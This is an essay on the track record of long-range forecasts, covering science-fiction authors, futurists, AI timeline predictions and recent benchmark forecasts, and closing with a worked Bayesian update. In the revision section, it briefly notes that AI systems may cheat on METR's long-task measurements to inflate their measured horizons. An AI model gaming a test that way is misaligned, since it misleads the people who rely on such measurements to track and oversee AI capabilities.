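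Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for predictions. Leaving out ambiguous cases, it graded 44% of Asimov's predictions as correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Most of the predictions were about a time at least thirty years ahead. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

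The software engineer Dan Luu tried to score the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list, but could calculate a hit rate for only three: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. The others had mostly been too vague or had made too few predictions that he could judge yet. He compared the futurists with people he remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu acknowledges that choosing people from memory could bias this comparison. He thinks the better predictors knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

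The two reviews examined different people, so both could be right. But even one person's hit rate can vary widely, as Kurzweil's does. An admirer counted 86% of the predictions on a Wikipedia list as correct, while Luu counted 7% of the same list. Karnofsky cites two other projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. The choice of predictions explains some of this variation, but the gap between 86% and 7% can only come from the grading.

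Karnofsky admits that he has no clear standard for what counts as "fine". A 45% hit rate would be excellent for predictions that each had a one in ten chance of coming true, and terrible if the chance was nine in ten. Arb rated how difficult each prediction was, but decades later, when it is hard to remember what once seemed obvious. Clarke did better on the predictions Arb rated difficult (14 right out of 24) than on his predictions as a whole, which may be luck or a sign that the ratings didn't capture difficulty well.

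Both reviews suggest that thoughtful people get a fair number of detailed long-range predictions right, but not enough to justify how confidently many of them wrote.

### How wording and selection bias the record

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why we learn so little from old predictions. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 4% too high. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not easy to check, because nobody had specified how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Whether it passes depends on how strict the grader is.

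Researchers can exclude vague predictions, as Kott and Perconti did, but the remaining ones come from writers who were willing to make specific predictions. Those writers may have been unusually well informed or unusually rash, so excluding vague predictions could raise or lower the hit rate.

Kott and Perconti also removed caveats, so a writer's claim that a weapon was possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist. Suppose a writer gave each of ten weapons a 40% chance of appearing, and four appeared. His forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but this method would give him a hit rate of 40% and make him look like a poor forecaster.

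Selective reporting can also make a poor forecaster look good, because few readers will look up the failed predictions. As Luu points out, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has twenty successes to put on a book jacket.

These hit rates leave out the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps a more profound limitation than their graders' subjectivity, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. A forecaster could score well for decades on the questions she thought of and still miss the most important development.

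### A famous result about AI predictions, and its correction

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the author had given a range. About a third of the dates were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The paper found no support for a popular joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors with an estimated lifespan, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

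The claim people most often cite from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts' dates look just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. If true, it would suggest that experts know nothing useful about timing. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace showed that the public spreadsheet had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

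Armstrong then divided the predictors into four groups. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of the predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and a difference between groups doesn't show which group is right. But the paper is no longer good evidence that expertise makes no difference.

Published dates are also a biased sample of what researchers believed. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, thinks they lean early because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s supports this. The few public predictions from before 1980 were too early, but most of the much larger number of computer scientists he surveyed apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. His whole survey counts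 as one prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Nobody built one, so his Brier score on this forecast is above 0.25. It would be 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.81 if he meant 90%, but we can't tell from his wording what probability he had in mind.

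The failed forecast is weaker evidence against Good than it seems. A sceptic who in 1965 gave such a machine a 5% chance would have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.95. If Good meant 55%, he gave that outcome a probability of 0.45, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 2.1. If he meant 90%, the factor is 9.5.

One of the two forecasts in Vinge's 1993 essay was that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". That period ended in 2023 without any such intelligence, so on the usual reading the forecast was wrong. A defender could say that people already had sufficient means and hadn't worked out how to use them, but a forecast that allows this defence can hardly fail.

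In his second forecast, he said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't happen before 2005, and 2030 hasn't passed, so the forecast is still open.

Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 10% chance on each side, and that he spread the other 80% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed, which rules out about 68 percentage points. About 12 points remain for the next four years and 10 for later dates. Under his forecast, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then 12/22, or about 55%. That figure reflects only his assumed probabilities and the passage of time, so judging whether it is reasonable today requires looking at what AI systems can do.

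### Recent forecasts about AI

Older forecasts of human-level AI tended to be too early, but recent forecasts have often underestimated how quickly AI test results would improve. In the 2022 tournament that collected estimates of extinction risk, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

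The Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which makes the two groups look almost equally wrong. A logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) when the event happens, separates them more clearly, at 3.8 and 2.5. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring for rare catastrophes because it heavily penalises people who treat a disaster as nearly impossible. On this question, the specialists gave the actual result almost four times the probability that the other group did.

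One question is weak evidence, but the institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results also suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These misses probably share a cause, since a few advances in training improved results on many tests at once. They justify moving up forecasts for the next benchmark more than forecasts for changes in the economy, because the gap between performance on tests and performance in real work may be widening.

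The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It couldn't calculate a Brier score because the scenario describes one course of events without giving each event a probability. The project has since said that it considered this course plausible and roughly the most likely, but wasn't confident in it. For the grading, it compared the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. The first grading put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later one at about 75%.

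Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace is only a mild delay so far. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 32 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 32 months of events would take about 49 months and end in May 2029. At 75%, they would take about 43 months and end in November 2028. But most of the dramatic events in the scenario depend on AI research speeding itself up, and ordinary progress at three-quarters of the expected rate doesn't test whether that will happen.

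Larger groups have changed their dates too. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asking some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
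|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the first date hardly moved, while the second became 26 years later. Over the next year, both became much earlier. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet their answers in 2023 were 69 years apart, so quoting only one leaves out most of the uncertainty.

In early 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that "weakly general AI", which requires one system to pass a short list of tests, would arrive in about 2026. By July 2026, that date had moved later, to August 2028. The median date for a more demanding "first general AI system" had moved earlier, from about fifty years away in 2020 to October 2032. Because these questions have written criteria, Metaculus will eventually be able to score the forecasts. Until then, a changed date shows only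 that forecasters changed their minds, possibly in reaction to one another.

### Working out a revision

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change her credence when a result comes in. Suppose she thinks the trend in AI time horizons is equally likely to continue or to slow. She picks a result that would help distinguish these two hypotheses, such as the best published 50% horizon at least doubling in the next six months on an unchanged set of tasks. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if the trend continues and 0.2 if it slows.

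Suppose the horizon does double. The probability that the trend continues and this result appears is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The probability that the trend slows and it appears anyway is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Her new credence in continuation is the first figure as a share of the total:

0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

If the horizon doesn't double, the two products are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so her credence falls to 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33.

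Before the result, she gave the doubling a probability of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.4. Her expected credence afterwards is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.5, the same as at the start. Expected credence equals starting credence whatever the numbers. If one result would raise her credence, its absence must lower it. Someone who expects the evidence to raise her credence on balance should already have raised it.

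Her revised credence also changes her next forecast. With a credence of 0.75 in continuation, she should give another doubling in the following six months a probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, up from 0.4. If that doubling also occurs, her credence in continuation rises to 0.9.

The calculation is only as reliable as the 0.6 and the 0.2, so she should write them down before she sees the result. Someone who chooses them afterwards can justify almost any conclusion. Her two hypotheses also leave out the possibility that the measurement is wrong, which is a serious omission given METR's difficulties with long tasks and cheating. If systems could double their measured horizon by cheating, she should give a doubling a higher probability under "it slows". If she used 0.4 instead of 0.2, a doubling would raise her credence only from 0.5 to 0.6.

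### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecast date that keeps moving is a warning sign, though an honest forecaster's date can also move. If she gives an event a 10% chance each year, her median date is always between six and seven years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without the event. We should judge her by whether she keeps the old forecast on record and accepts the score it earned. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that by 2016 he expected this by 2029. The predicted date had moved eighteen years later in fifteen years, and he was still using the same method.

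People can make a failed forecast look correct by redefining a term, even if they don't change the date. Some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin, because he said in an interview that the world would adopt an accounting system in which wealth was energy, and computers use energy to create bitcoins. Luu listened to the interview and found that Bitcoin is very different from the system Fuller described. Similarly, an enthusiast can relax the definition of "human-level AI" until an existing system meets it, and a sceptic can tighten it each time a system gets close. A forecaster can prevent both by specifying the tests in advance and naming someone else to judge the results.

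Some forecasters never name a result that would lower their confidence. Tetlock and colleagues found this on both sides of the debate over whether long-range forecasting is possible. Skeptics can dismiss any success as luck or an easy question, while proponents can blame any failure on the wrong experts or a badly designed study. They propose that the two sides agree on bets beforehand, with each stating how much a given result would change its mind.

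A forecaster can win precise bets by choosing safe ones. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets that had closed, but Luu notes that Caplan mostly takes the safe side against people who have made rash claims. Such bets are good for exposing rash claims, but someone who bets only against change will never predict a major change until it is nearly certain. The port's forecaster needs to include some questions on which she could easily be wrong, such as whether the horizon will double in six months, and to publish the 0.33 as well as the 0.75.
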